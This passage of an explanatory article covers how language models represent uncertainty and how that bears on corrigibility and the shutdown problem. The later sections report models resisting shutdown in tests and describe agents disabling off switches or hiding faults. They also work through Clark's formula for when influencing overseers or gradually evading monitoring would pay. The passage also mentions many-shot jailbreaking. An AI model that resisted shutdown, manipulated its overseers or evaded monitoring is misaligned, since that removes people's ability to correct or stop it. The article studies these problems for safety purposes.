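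They changed this probability in two ways. They put up to 128 earlier questions in the prompt, all with the persona's answers. They also used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations in one layer of the network. To get the vector, they took the average activations on one set of examples and subtracted the average on a contrasting set. Their equation combines both effects:

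log-odds of the persona = a × m + b + γ × N^(1 − α)

Here *N* is the number of examples in the prompt and *m* is the steering strength. The researchers fitted the other four numbers to the data. *b* is the starting log-odds, *a* and γ set the size of the two effects, and α sets how quickly additional examples lose weight.

If α were 0, every example would add the same weight, as each reading from the robot's sensor does. Bigelow and colleagues allow a higher α because earlier studies had found diminishing returns from longer prompts. The table uses invented values: an initial −30 dB, a γ of 10 dB and an α of 0.5. With this α, the combined weight of the examples grows with the square root of their number.

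| Examples in the prompt | Log-odds | Probability | Probability with steering worth 10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −30 dB | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 1 | −20 dB | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 4 | −10 dB | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0 dB | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| 16 | 10 dB | 0.91 | 0.99 |

Each added example raises the log-odds by less than the one before, but the probability jumps from 0.09 to 0.91 between 4 and 16 examples. Bigelow and colleagues connect this to many-shot jailbreaking, in which a long prompt full of harmful answers suddenly overcomes a model's safety training. Steering changes how many examples it takes to reach the jump, and here it reduces the number needed for even odds from nine to four.

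To test the equation, the researchers fitted it to data from some steering strengths and predicted each model's average behaviour at the others. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. The predicted number of examples needed for even odds also correlated with the actual number (0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B). In a different task, where the prompt taught the model to swap the labels for positive, neutral and negative financial news, the correlation was 0.96.

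The equation works only for moderate steering. For the three most harmful personas, it held in Llama-3.1-8B for strengths between about −3 and 3. With much stronger steering, the equation would predict near-certainty, but the answers drifted towards 50/50 however many examples the prompt contained. In another model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. The equation also fits averages over many prompts better than individual prompts.

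Bigelow and colleagues interpret the examples as evidence and steering as a change in the prior, because steering shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the prompt. The equation can't confirm this interpretation, because one extra piece of evidence with a fixed weight would have the same effect on the total log-odds.

### Does the model store log-odds?

A good fit to behaviour does not show that a language model stores log-odds. The warehouse robot, for example, makes the same predictions whether it stores probabilities or log-odds, as long as it updates by conditioning and does not round.

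The output step also makes a log-odds pattern likely, because the odds of "yes" against "no" depend only on the difference between their logits. Anything that adds to this difference produces an S-shaped curve, even if no part of the network represents a belief about the persona. Other S-shaped curves would fit about as well. The cumulative normal curve, suitably scaled, stays within 0.01 of the log-odds curve, so a correlation of 0.98 isn't enough to distinguish them.

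The steering results are better evidence than the effect of examples, because they come from changing the activations directly. "Yes" fitted the persona for only half of the statements, so a vector that just favoured "yes" would not have worked. A fixed vector shifted the log-odds by a roughly constant amount. If the steered layer had held the probability itself and later layers had passed it on unchanged, the vector should have shifted the probability by the same amount whether it started at 0.01 or 0.5. This suggests that later layers treat movement in that direction as a change in log-odds, at least over a moderate range. It doesn't show that the model keeps a running total of evidence there.

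### Belief states as points in a triangle

Other research uses a process about which researchers can calculate the correct beliefs. A hidden Markov model moves randomly among hidden states and emits tokens. An observer who sees only the tokens can calculate the probability of each hidden state and update it with every new token. With three states, these probabilities correspond to a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state.

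*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states. A belief about the current state assigns a probability to each of the three, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Over all possible token sequences, the correct beliefs form a fractal. The researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, only to predict the process's next token. They then looked for a linear map from its residual stream, the activations that pass from layer to layer, to the correct beliefs. The mapped activations closely reproduced the fractal, so the probabilities could be read off linearly in this network.

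*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) examines how the network arrives at these points. It describes attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, as moving information within the triangle until the correct arrangement forms.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five such processes at once, each with a three-dimensional state. They encoded each combination of the five outputs as a single token, so nothing in the data showed that there were five processes. Representing every combination of states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes only 10. After training, about 10 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, and a linear map again recovered the correct beliefs about each process.

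The robot saves memory in the same way when it treats 20 aisles as independent and stores 20 numbers instead of over a million. In both cases, predictions get worse when the things treated as independent are not. When Shai and colleagues made the processes depend on one another, the networks still began by tracking them separately and added dimensions only gradually as training continued.

These are small networks trained on artificial data. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched for similar shapes in large pretrained language models. The search is difficult because a group of features can form a triangle by dividing up some variable between them, without representing any mixture of beliefs. Only one group of features had evidence from both prediction and direct intervention that its shape encoded a belief.

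### Do the two findings conflict?

Log-odds are not a linear function of probability. Moving from a probability of 0.5 to 0.9 and moving from 0.9 to 0.988 both raise the log-odds by about 9.5 dB, but the first move changes the probability more than four times as much. A single direction in the activations therefore can't be linear in both probability and log-odds over the whole range.

The two findings are still compatible. A network's activations have many directions, so the network could represent probabilities along some and log-odds along others. The studies also concern different quantities, namely the hidden state of a process that generated the training data and whether a general-purpose chat model will answer as a persona.

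Log-odds are convenient for updating, while linear probabilities are convenient for predicting the next token. The correct probability of that token is the average of its probabilities under each hidden state, weighted by how probable each state is.

A direct test would look for both formats in the same network when it is almost certain of something. Credences of 0.999 and 0.9999 are nearly the same point in the triangle but differ by 10 dB in log-odds, so a noisy record of the probabilities alone wouldn't be enough to determine how much contrary evidence should reverse the network's belief. Mess3 is not well suited to this test because its hidden state keeps changing, which limits how certain an observer can become, just as the chance of a new blockage limited the robot's confidence.

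### Do models respond correctly to evidence?

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) tested how different kinds of evidence affect a model's confidence in *From Evidence to Belief*. They paired questions with passages of varying quality and gave them to 2024 versions of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o. The table shows the results for science questions from the SciQ dataset when the models stated their own confidence.

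| Evidence in the prompt | GPT-3.5-turbo: confidence | GPT-3.5-turbo: accuracy | GPT-4o: confidence | GPT-4o: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 67.0% | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| Correct passage | 94.3% | 84.1% | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| About half of the correct passage | 92.8% | 77.0% | 94.8% | 82.0% |
| Correct passage plus sentences that contradict it | 94.5% | 84.7% | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| Right answer from a guess or vague memory | 83.5% | 85.4% | 90.2% | 88.0% |
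| Passage about another question | 71.4% | 53.0% | 86.1% | 70.0% |
| Passage with false statements | 82.7% | 57.2% | 87.5% | 67.5% |

Correct passages raised confidence, and half a passage raised it less, as they should. An irrelevant passage lowered both models' confidence, although it should leave an agent's credence unchanged. Accuracy also fell, so the lower confidence was partly appropriate. The models' underlying mistake was letting an irrelevant passage affect their answers.

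Contradictory sentences had almost no effect when the correct passage was also there. Kim and colleagues suggest that the models can filter out the false sentences.

Confidence after a false passage is harder to interpret, because the model states its confidence in whatever answer it gives. On maths problems from the GSM8K dataset, false reasoning raised GPT-3.5-turbo's confidence from 74.0% to 93.1%, while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. Kim and colleagues count a model as failing when false evidence doesn't lower its confidence. But a model that treated the passage as reliable and switched to the answer the passage supported would also become more confident. To tell this apart from a failure to update, researchers would need to track the model's credence in one fixed answer.

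Kim and colleagues found that when answers were presented as guesses or vague memories, both models used them and became more accurate, but did not state more confidence. Two other measures of confidence, token probabilities and how often repeated samples agreed, rose slightly.

In a separate test, every passage supported the correct answer, but some were stronger evidence than others. Both models' stated confidence was higher when the passage cited a reputable source rather than an anonymous post, or a controlled experiment rather than a witness, but their accuracy was not always higher.

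### Adding up evidence

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measures changes in stated belief in decibans, Turing's unit of evidence. One test gives a model two findings that are identical except that one supports a claim and the other counts against it, then compares the effect of presenting both together with the sum of their separate effects. For Qwen3 in its non-thinking mode, the typical discrepancy was 7.5 dB. This is a factor of almost six in the odds, enough to move a credence from 0.5 to 0.15 or 0.85. Further training reduced the discrepancy in all three variants tested. A second test moves the same finding to different positions in the prompt, which shouldn't materially change the final belief. Models that forecast well overall were not necessarily consistent in these tests.

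A model can also give the right probability but change it too little or too much when it gets new evidence. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) compares models with a Bayesian observer to separate a belief from the amount of evidence behind it. An observer who starts with a flat prior and sees a coin land heads in half of its tosses will give heads a probability of 0.5. If 20 new tosses then produce 4 heads, that probability should fall to 0.31 if the observer had seen 10 earlier tosses, but only to 0.45 if the observer had seen 100.

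The same comparison applies when a user tells the model that a coin lands heads 90% of the time. A model that takes this as certain keeps its probability of heads at 0.9 however the coin lands, like the robot that can't stop believing the aisle is clear. An observer who allows for error should keep the figure while the tosses fit it and abandon it when they don't. Suppose the observer has a credence of 0.9 that the user is right, and considers every bias equally likely if the user is wrong. Four heads in five tosses would raise that credence from 0.9 to 0.95, but ten heads in 20 tosses would reduce it from 0.9 to about 0.001. If the user tells the model to *assume* a 90% chance, the correct probability of heads is 0.9 regardless of the tosses.

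Designers can avoid relying on a language model's arithmetic by storing the log-odds in a separate program. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) tests this in a forecasting system. When asked directly for the weight of each piece of evidence, the model gave weights that were too large and often in the wrong direction. Asking it to score the evidence from 0 to 10 under each of two hypotheses worked better. The program adds 0.5 to both scores, multiplies the logarithm of their ratio by a constant, and adds the result to the log-odds. The added 0.5 limits the ratio to at most 21, or about 13 dB, so no single observation can produce certainty.

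### Intervals instead of a single score

A single confidence score is as ambiguous in a language model as in the robot, so Manchingal and colleagues use a credal set instead. They train five adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, for one pretrained model. All five learn from the same dataset, but with different settings and different random samples of the examples. The smallest and largest probabilities that the adapters assign to an answer serve as its lower and upper probabilities.

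The system commits to an answer only if that answer's lower probability is above the upper probability of every alternative. If answer A has a range of 0.6 to 0.8 and answer B has a range of 0.1 to 0.3, the system answers A. If B's upper probability were 0.65, it would return both. This rule is stricter than maximality, which would still reject B if every adapter gave A a higher probability than B.

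For open-ended questions, the system first groups answers that mean the same thing, so "special" and "Special" don't count as a disagreement. It can't list every possible answer, so it adds the probability of the unlisted ones to each upper limit. This makes it more cautious when the adapters spread their probability over many answers.

Manchingal and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, the models committed to an answer on 31% to 48% of questions. When the researchers replaced the passage with a wrong one, this fell to between 4% and 8%. The table compares the lower probability with the best single score from each alternative, for Gemma-2-9B. The first two rows show accuracy on the 80% of questions with the highest confidence. In the last two rows, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

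| Test | One model | Five adapters, averaged | Five adapters, lower probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, CoQA | 79.5% | 84.5% | 85.0% |
| Accuracy, TriviaQA with a passage | 72.5% | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| Detecting a wrong passage, CoQA | 0.754 | 0.854 | 0.873 |
| Detecting a wrong passage, TriviaQA | 0.697 | 0.723 | 0.882 |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from training five adapters, and keeping the range instead of the average added little. The range was more useful for detecting wrong passages, though the averaged adapters did better on Qwen2.5-7B. The rule also needs no confidence threshold, so designers don't have to choose and test one.

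The range across the five adapters shows how much the answer depends on arbitrary choices in training, which is only one source of uncertainty. Because all five share the same pretrained model, they can agree on its mistakes. Adding adapters can widen the range but cannot shrink it, and Manchingal and colleagues acknowledge that five probably leave it too narrow.

A model can also be prompted to state its uncertainty directly, which requires no extra adapters. In *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) ask a model for a lower and an upper probability, and also build intervals from several stated predictions. They argue that questions designed for single probabilities fail when a question is ambiguous, when a model learns from examples in its prompt, and when it reflects on its own answers. An interval lets the model answer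 "between 0.1 and 0.9" where it would otherwise have to say 0.5. The stated limits are still generated text, so they need the same checks as any other stated confidence.

Some credal sets in this literature describe something other than belief. *The Geometry of Creative Variability* (Garces Arias, Rodemann and Heumann, 2025) uses the term for the range of variety in stories by people and by four language models, including Gemma-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A wide set means that the variety differs a lot from one writing prompt to another. It does not measure how much a model knows.

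### What does "unlikely" mean?

Models often express uncertainty in words. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put a number from 0 to 100 on each of 11 such expressions, and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and agreed closely with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The biggest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. People also disagree with each other about this word, with some placing it near 0 and others near 50.

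The models generally gave higher numbers than people did, including for "unlikely" and "improbable". If a model calls a side effect unlikely, a patient may therefore think it rarer than the number the model gives for that word. The models' numbers were also more symmetrical. Their averages for "likely" and "unlikely" added up to about 96, closer to 100 than the 85 for people.

Petridis and colleagues then gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and separately asked what number that word meant. The second number differed from the first by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 27 for GPT-5.4-nano. Always answering 50 would give an average error of about 25. Mistral-7B's answers were statistically indistinguishable from chance.

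Asking a model for an explanation usually made its numbers more consistent but sometimes introduced new mistakes. GPT-OSS-20B once gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it had estimated how often the prompt's wording would occur in ordinary text.

A model can understand a word as people do and still use it differently. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a number to each confidence phrase GPT-4o used when answering SciQ questions, based on how often the answers were correct. The number for "almost certain" was 0.68, compared with 0.92 in studies of people. For "very likely" it was 0.36, compared with 0.85, and for "likely" it was 0. The fit used only 300 questions from each dataset, so the number for any one phrase may depend on very few answers.

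These numbers measure how reliable GPT-4o's answers are when it uses a word, whereas Petridis and colleagues measured what models take the word to mean. On GSM8K's maths problems, the human values for GPT-4o's words scored 0.41 at separating its correct answers from its incorrect ones, which is worse than the chance score of 0.5. The fitted values raised the score to about 0.6.

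## Does the representation affect whether an agent accepts correction?

An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it. Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the term in 2015. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists their four requirements:

- The agent tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to change it or switch it off.
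- It doesn't manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break.
- It keeps itself open to correction and shutdown as it develops.

An agent with almost any goal has a reason to resist being shut off, because it usually can't achieve the goal once it is off. One proposed remedy is to make the agent uncertain about what people want, so that it learns something useful from an order to stop. If this works, an agent's corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, depends partly on how it represents uncertainty.

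### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that wants whatever is best for a human but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot is considering an action that is worth *U* to the human, where *U* may be negative. It has three options:

- act without asking, which is worth *U*
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- propose the action and let the human either allow it or switch the robot off

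Suppose the human is rational, and so allows the action only if *U* isn't negative. Deferring to the human then gives the robot the benefit of every good action and avoids the harm of every bad one. Deferring is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative, even if the robot is very confident that the action is good.

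The argument requires the human's decision to carry information about *U*. If the robot were switched off at random, waiting to see whether this happened would never beat the better of the other two options.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also show that if the robot is certain of *U*, deferring is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational, because the robot learns nothing from the human's decision and any mistake the human makes can only worsen the outcome. Sometimes a robot should ignore the human. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

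### When should the robot ask?

The warehouse robot can play this game with an operator. The payoffs here are invented to illustrate the calculation. Driving on earns 1 point if the aisle is clear and loses 10 if it is blocked, and switching off earns 0. The operator makes the wrong decision 5% of the time, whether the aisle is clear or blocked. If the robot's credence in "clear" is *p*, its options are worth:

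drive on = p − 10 × (1 − p)

ask the operator = 0.95 × p − 10 × 0.05 × (1 − p)

Asking is better than driving on if the odds of "clear" are below 190 to 1 (10 × 0.95 / 0.05). The table applies the formulas to the robot's usual starting odds of 999 to 1 and the same four "blocked" readings.

| "Blocked" readings | Log-odds of "clear" | Value of driving on | Value of asking | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
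| 0 | 30 dB | 0.989 | 0.949 | drive on |
| 1 | 20 dB | 0.891 | 0.936 | ask |
| 2 | 10 dB | −0.001 | 0.818 | ask |
| 3 | 0 dB | −4.503 | 0.225 | ask |
| 4 | −10 dB | −9.001 | −0.368 | switch off |

Without an operator, the robot would drive on if its log-odds that the aisle is clear were above 10 dB, because a collision is ten times as bad as a successful trip is good. The operator is 19 times as likely to say "stop" if the aisle is blocked as if it is clear, so a "stop" lowers the log-odds by 12.8 dB. The robot therefore asks whenever its log-odds are within 12.8 dB of the threshold, between −2.8 and 22.8 dB. At 30 dB, a "stop" would lower them only to 17.2 dB, where the robot would still rather drive, so it has no reason to ask.

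A robot with a credence of 0.999 asks if a collision would lose it more than about 53 points. With a credence of exactly 1, it never asks, because it multiplies the loss by 0 and so values driving on at 1 and asking at 0.95, however terrible a collision would be. Adding a fallback belief, as a lexicographic hierarchy does, doesn't change this, because the robot's first distribution already favours driving on.

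*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives the general calculation for any beliefs about *U*. The human can also have different error rates for good and bad actions. A very confident robot will defer to an operator who misses many real problems, as long as the operator rarely raises false alarms. If the operator catches every blockage but also stops the robot in half of all clear aisles, a "stop" provides only 3 dB of evidence, and the robot drives on without asking at any odds above 20 to 1. If the operator instead misses half of all blockages but never stops the robot needlessly, the robot is willing to ask however confident it is.

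*Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which an agent that learns people's values will shut down when it should. One is that the human never requests shutdown needlessly. Another is that the agent knows what the human has observed. Otherwise, the human might have a good reason to stop the agent that the agent doesn't know about.

Designers could therefore make the robot more willing to defer by making a "stop" more reliable. If two operators make independent mistakes and the robot stops only when both tell it to, the threshold rises from 190 to 1 to 3,610 to 1, so the robot at 999 to 1 asks. However, neither operator can then stop the robot alone.

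### Ranges and ranks

Now suppose the robot's credal set contains every credence in "clear" from 0.9 to 0.999.

| Option | Value at 0.9 | Value at 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on | −0.1 | 0.989 |
| Ask the operator | 0.805 | 0.949 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |

Under maximin, the robot chooses the option with the best worst case, which is to ask. Under maximality, it rules out switching off because asking is better across the whole range. But it can't rank asking against driving on, because each is better at one end of the range, so it may do either. The same beliefs therefore require deference under maximin but only permit it under maximality.

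Under maximin, the robot chooses exactly as it would with a single credence of 0.9, the lowest in its range, because driving on and asking both have their worst value there. Its caution therefore doesn't come from the width of the range. After two readings other than "blocked", the lower end of the range rises to odds of about 745 to 1, and the robot then drives on without asking under either rule.

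A vacuous set, which represents complete ignorance by including every credence from 0 to 1, doesn't make the robot defer either. The worst case is −10 for driving on, −0.5 for asking and 0 for switching off, so a robot that follows maximin switches itself off.

Ranks alone can't determine the choice, because they are the same whether the penalty for a collision is 10 points or 10,000. If each rank stands for a factor of ten, the threshold of 190 lies between ranks 2 and 3, but that answer relies on probabilities.

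### Learning what people want

In the aisle example, the robot's beliefs are given. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, add a stage in which the robot learns the human's preferences from a set of choices. They prove that if the human sometimes makes mistakes, the robot will defer only if it is uncertain about those preferences. Uncertainty alone is not enough to make it defer, as the robot at 999 to 1 also shows.

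In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy comparisons between options, a robot that kept only its single best estimate of the preferences never deferred. Robots that also tracked their uncertainty, in one of three ways, sometimes deferred. The differences between the three were small, so the way a robot represented its uncertainty mattered much less than whether it represented any.

Asking can also have drawbacks, such as taking up the operator's time. In that case, a robot that is sure of the human's preferences never asks, even if the human is perfectly rational, because it expects to learn nothing from the answer.

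Benavoli and colleagues also consider people who can't say which of two options is better, which may happen because the options' values are too close to tell apart. The value of asking is then a set of two numbers instead of one. Under a strict rule, the robot defers only if the lower number is at least as high as the value of each alternative, while a lenient rule requires this only of the higher number. The choice of decision rule can therefore determine whether the robot defers, as it can with maximin and maximality.

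People may also have conflicting aims, such as fast deliveries and undamaged goods. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that it is a mistake to force people to choose in such cases. Someone who has to pick between a fast route and a safe one may pick differently on different days. The robot will interpret this variation as error, and if it is sure of the person's preferences, it will avoid their supervision even though they are perfectly rational.

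Developers usually collect preferences for training language models by forcing people to choose between options. Benavoli and colleagues recommend letting people answer that they can't compare the options. They prove that if the human is rational and can give this answer, no other option is better for the robot than deferring on every aim. This guarantee is limited, because the robot can still have no preference for deferring.

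### Fully updated deference

An agent that stores log-odds and never reaches certainty can still be unsafe, because it may stop asking even though it always has some reason to listen. The robot stops asking at 22.8 dB, far short of certainty. If it starts at even odds, three readings other than "blocked" will take it past that point.

The same happens when the agent learns about people's goals. In the off-switch game, suppose the robot believes an action is worth 1 on average, with normally distributed uncertainty, and the human is rational. The formula that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived gives the following advantage of deferring over acting:

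| Standard deviation of the robot's belief about *U* | Advantage of deferring |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 |
| 0.25 | 0.000002 |

The advantage of deferring never reaches zero, but even a tiny drawback to asking, or a small chance that the human makes a mistake, soon outweighs it. An agent that defers in order to learn therefore has no reason to defer once it has learned enough, which is known as the problem of fully updated deference. The agent may not even need to learn from the human. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) surveys the conditions for deference and includes a warning from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that an agent with another source of the same information might disable its off switch first, learn, and then decide.

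There is a good argument for such an agent to stop deferring if its confidence is justified. If the odds really are 999 to 1, asking loses the warehouse an average of 0.04 points a trip. But people want an off switch mainly for cases where the agent's confidence is unjustified.

Designers could limit the robot's confidence to 20 dB, much as OctoMap clamps its log-odds. The robot would then always ask before driving on. But the right limit depends on the stakes and the operator's reliability. If the operator's error rate were 10% instead of 5%, the threshold would fall to 19.5 dB, and the robot would again drive on without asking. The limit also makes the robot ask even when its evidence is good enough to go ahead.

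Private information can cause resistance too. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Garber and colleagues showed in 2025 that an agent may resist shutdown even if it has the same goals as the human, because one of them knows something the other doesn't. For instance, if the robot can see the whole aisle and the operator can see only half, the robot may expect that an order to stop is a mistake.

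### Doubt about facts and doubt about goals

The warehouse robot is uncertain whether the aisle is clear, but it treats the loss from a collision as known. If its designers enter that loss as 0.1 points instead of 10, the robot asks only when the odds that the aisle is clear are below 1.9 to 1, rather than below 190 to 1. After two "blocked" readings, the odds are about 10 to 1, so the robot drives on when it should ask. Its beliefs about the aisle are correct and open to revision, but no evidence about the aisle will make it reconsider the 0.1.

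The designers could make the robot uncertain about the loss as well. If it assigned equal probability to losses of 0.1 and 10, the expected loss would be 5.05 and the threshold about 96 to 1, provided the operator's error rate was the same in both cases. But this works only if the designers include the correct loss among the possibilities.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how such errors can cause an agent that learns what people want to fail. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In the paper's example, the human has one of two sets of preferences, each with a probability of 1/2. A risky action is worth 2 under the first set and −50 under the second, while a safe action is always worth 1. There is a 10% chance that the designers made a sign error, in which case the system calculates the risky action's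 value as 2 under the first set and +54 under the second.

A system with this error prefers the risky action whatever the human's preferences are. It treats instructions as evidence about those preferences, so no instruction can change its choice. The error and the −50 coincide in 5% of cases, for an average loss of 2.5 points, which is more than the human can hope to gain in the other cases. A shutdown button doesn't help, because the system ignores the order to shut down for the same reason.

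The theorem about deference doesn't apply here because it assumes that the agent's beliefs about the human's preferences are correct given its evidence. Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same problem as a wrong reward formula. A better format for uncertainty can't prevent this, because the faulty system may already be as uncertain as it should be about the human's preferences but isn't uncertain about the formula that contains the error.

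Other kinds of doubt are also easy to mistake for doubt about goals. For example, a language model may write that it isn't sure what the user wants, or its activations may encode several possible answers. Uncertainty about the objective affects deference only if the agent's decision rule treats the objective as something still to be learned. Clark argues that the usual way of training language models, against fixed measures of reward, doesn't produce such a rule.

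Doubt about facts can still give an agent some reason to defer. Clark points out that an agent that is sure of its goal may value oversight if it expects people to catch its mistakes. This is why the aisle robot asks at odds of 100 to 1. But such an agent defers only about how to achieve its goal, and only while it thinks the operator's judgment adds something to its own.

### Deference without uncertainty

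Some researchers want an agent to accept shutdown even when it is sure that shutdown is a mistake. The simplest method is to hard-code obedience to shutdown orders. In Carey's example, a system that always obeys them averages 0.9 points, because the human can tell it to take the safe action and shut it down if it doesn't.

Carey would rather rely on one small, verified component than on a whole prior and reward function. But a faulty system that knows about the component will avoid situations in which it can receive the shutdown order. Rewarding the system for shutting down makes it shut down even when it is working properly. If that reward exactly equals what it would otherwise have received, its behavior depends on incidental details, such as whether avoiding the shutdown button slightly raises or lowers its reward.

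The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a theorem that shows how general the difficulty is. An agent can press its shutdown button, leave it alone or try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Thorstad explains that under six assumptions, an agent that prefers the button unpressed will try to prevent the pressing, and one that prefers it pressed will press the button itself. One assumption is that the agent cares only about outcomes, not about whether it has interfered with the button. Making the agent uncertain doesn't avoid the theorem, which also covers preferences between uncertain outcomes. To avoid it, designers have to change the agent's preferences or how it chooses.

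Thorstad suggests distinguishing what an agent wants in general from what it wants given a request. A dog may want to eat something it has found in the street and yet drop it when its owner asks. In their second paper, Benavoli and colleagues build a preference of this kind into a robot. Suppose the designers give the robot 100 bonus points for obeying an order to stop. If ignoring the order would let it complete 200 more trips at 1 point each, the robot still scores higher by ignoring the order. An infinite bonus would prevent this, but infinity plus 1 equals infinity plus 2, so the robot could no longer choose between a good route and a bad one.

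Benavoli and colleagues therefore give each of the robot's options two scores, one for how well it complies with the order and one for how well it serves the task. The robot compares task scores only when the compliance scores are equal, so no amount of confidence about the task can outweigh an order to stop. A lexicographic hierarchy of beliefs has the same structure, applied here to values.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also proves that a small set of reward functions is enough for corrigibility in a version of the off-switch game with private information. *The Oversight Game* describes this approach as lexicographic too, and as needing no uncertainty about preferences. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) instead gives a method for converting an agent's existing goal into one that leads it to accept updates.

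Strict priorities cause trouble when consequences are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a robot with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive a car, since every journey carries some risk of death. They think an order to shut down is clear enough to avoid this problem. But if driving to a distant aisle made the robot even slightly more likely to miss an order, a strict priority on receiving orders could keep it beside the transmitter. Their model also takes the order as given, so it doesn't cover a robot that hides a fault to avoid being told to stop.

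Benavoli and colleagues suggest similar priorities for language models, with the developer's instructions above the user's. Tests of models from 2025 show why this might be useful. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models maths problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Asking them to allow the shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Most models resisted more when the same kind of request was in the system prompt, which is meant to take precedence over the user's instructions.

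Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. These experiments didn't measure the models' uncertainty, so they can't show whether uncertainty contributed to the resistance. They do show that a model can appear to resist because its instructions are unclear.

Thornley proposes giving the agent incomplete preferences. Between runs of the same length, the agent would prefer the one with better results, but it would have no preference between a shorter run and a longer one. It would then have no reason to give anything up to get a longer run by disabling its shutdown button.

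The warehouse robot with a range of credences also lacked a preference, in its case between asking and driving on. That was only because of what it believed, and two more readings gave it one. Thornley's gap is in what the agent values, so evidence doesn't close it. But the gap doesn't by itself stop the agent from interfering with the button. If the agent loses nothing by interfering, it might still do so despite having no preference either way, so the designers also need a rule for such cases.

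Thorstad objects that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", meaning that they make agents perform worse. Whether these solutions are worth the lost performance depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown when it matters, and Thorstad thinks existing arguments and experiments do not settle this.

Clark considers an agent that is already sure of its goal and sees nothing to learn from being overridden. For such an agent, the possibility of an override is simply a cost. Clark compares accepting that cost with trying to reduce it, for example by influencing the overseers:

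net gain = (chance of success × cost avoided) − cost of trying − (chance of provoking an override × extra loss)

Suppose the possibility of an override lowers the agent's expected score by 2 points. Trying to influence the overseers uses up 0.1 points and has a 50% chance of avoiding 1.5 of the 2 points of loss. It also has a 20% chance of provoking an override, which would take away 20 points, 18 more than the agent already expects to lose. On average, the attempt lowers the agent's score by 2.95 points, so the agent does better by accepting oversight. If the chance of provoking an override were only 1%, the attempt would raise the score by 0.47 points on average.

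Clark advises designing the override so that an agent loses little by accepting it and a lot by evading it. This works even on an agent with a credence of 1, whereas the off-switch game works on such an agent only if the human is perfect. But it relies on people being able to detect and punish interference, and a more capable agent is more likely to interfere successfully. Clark acknowledges that the comparison covers only one round. An agent might spend several rounds making itself harder to monitor, until it would lose little by evading the override.
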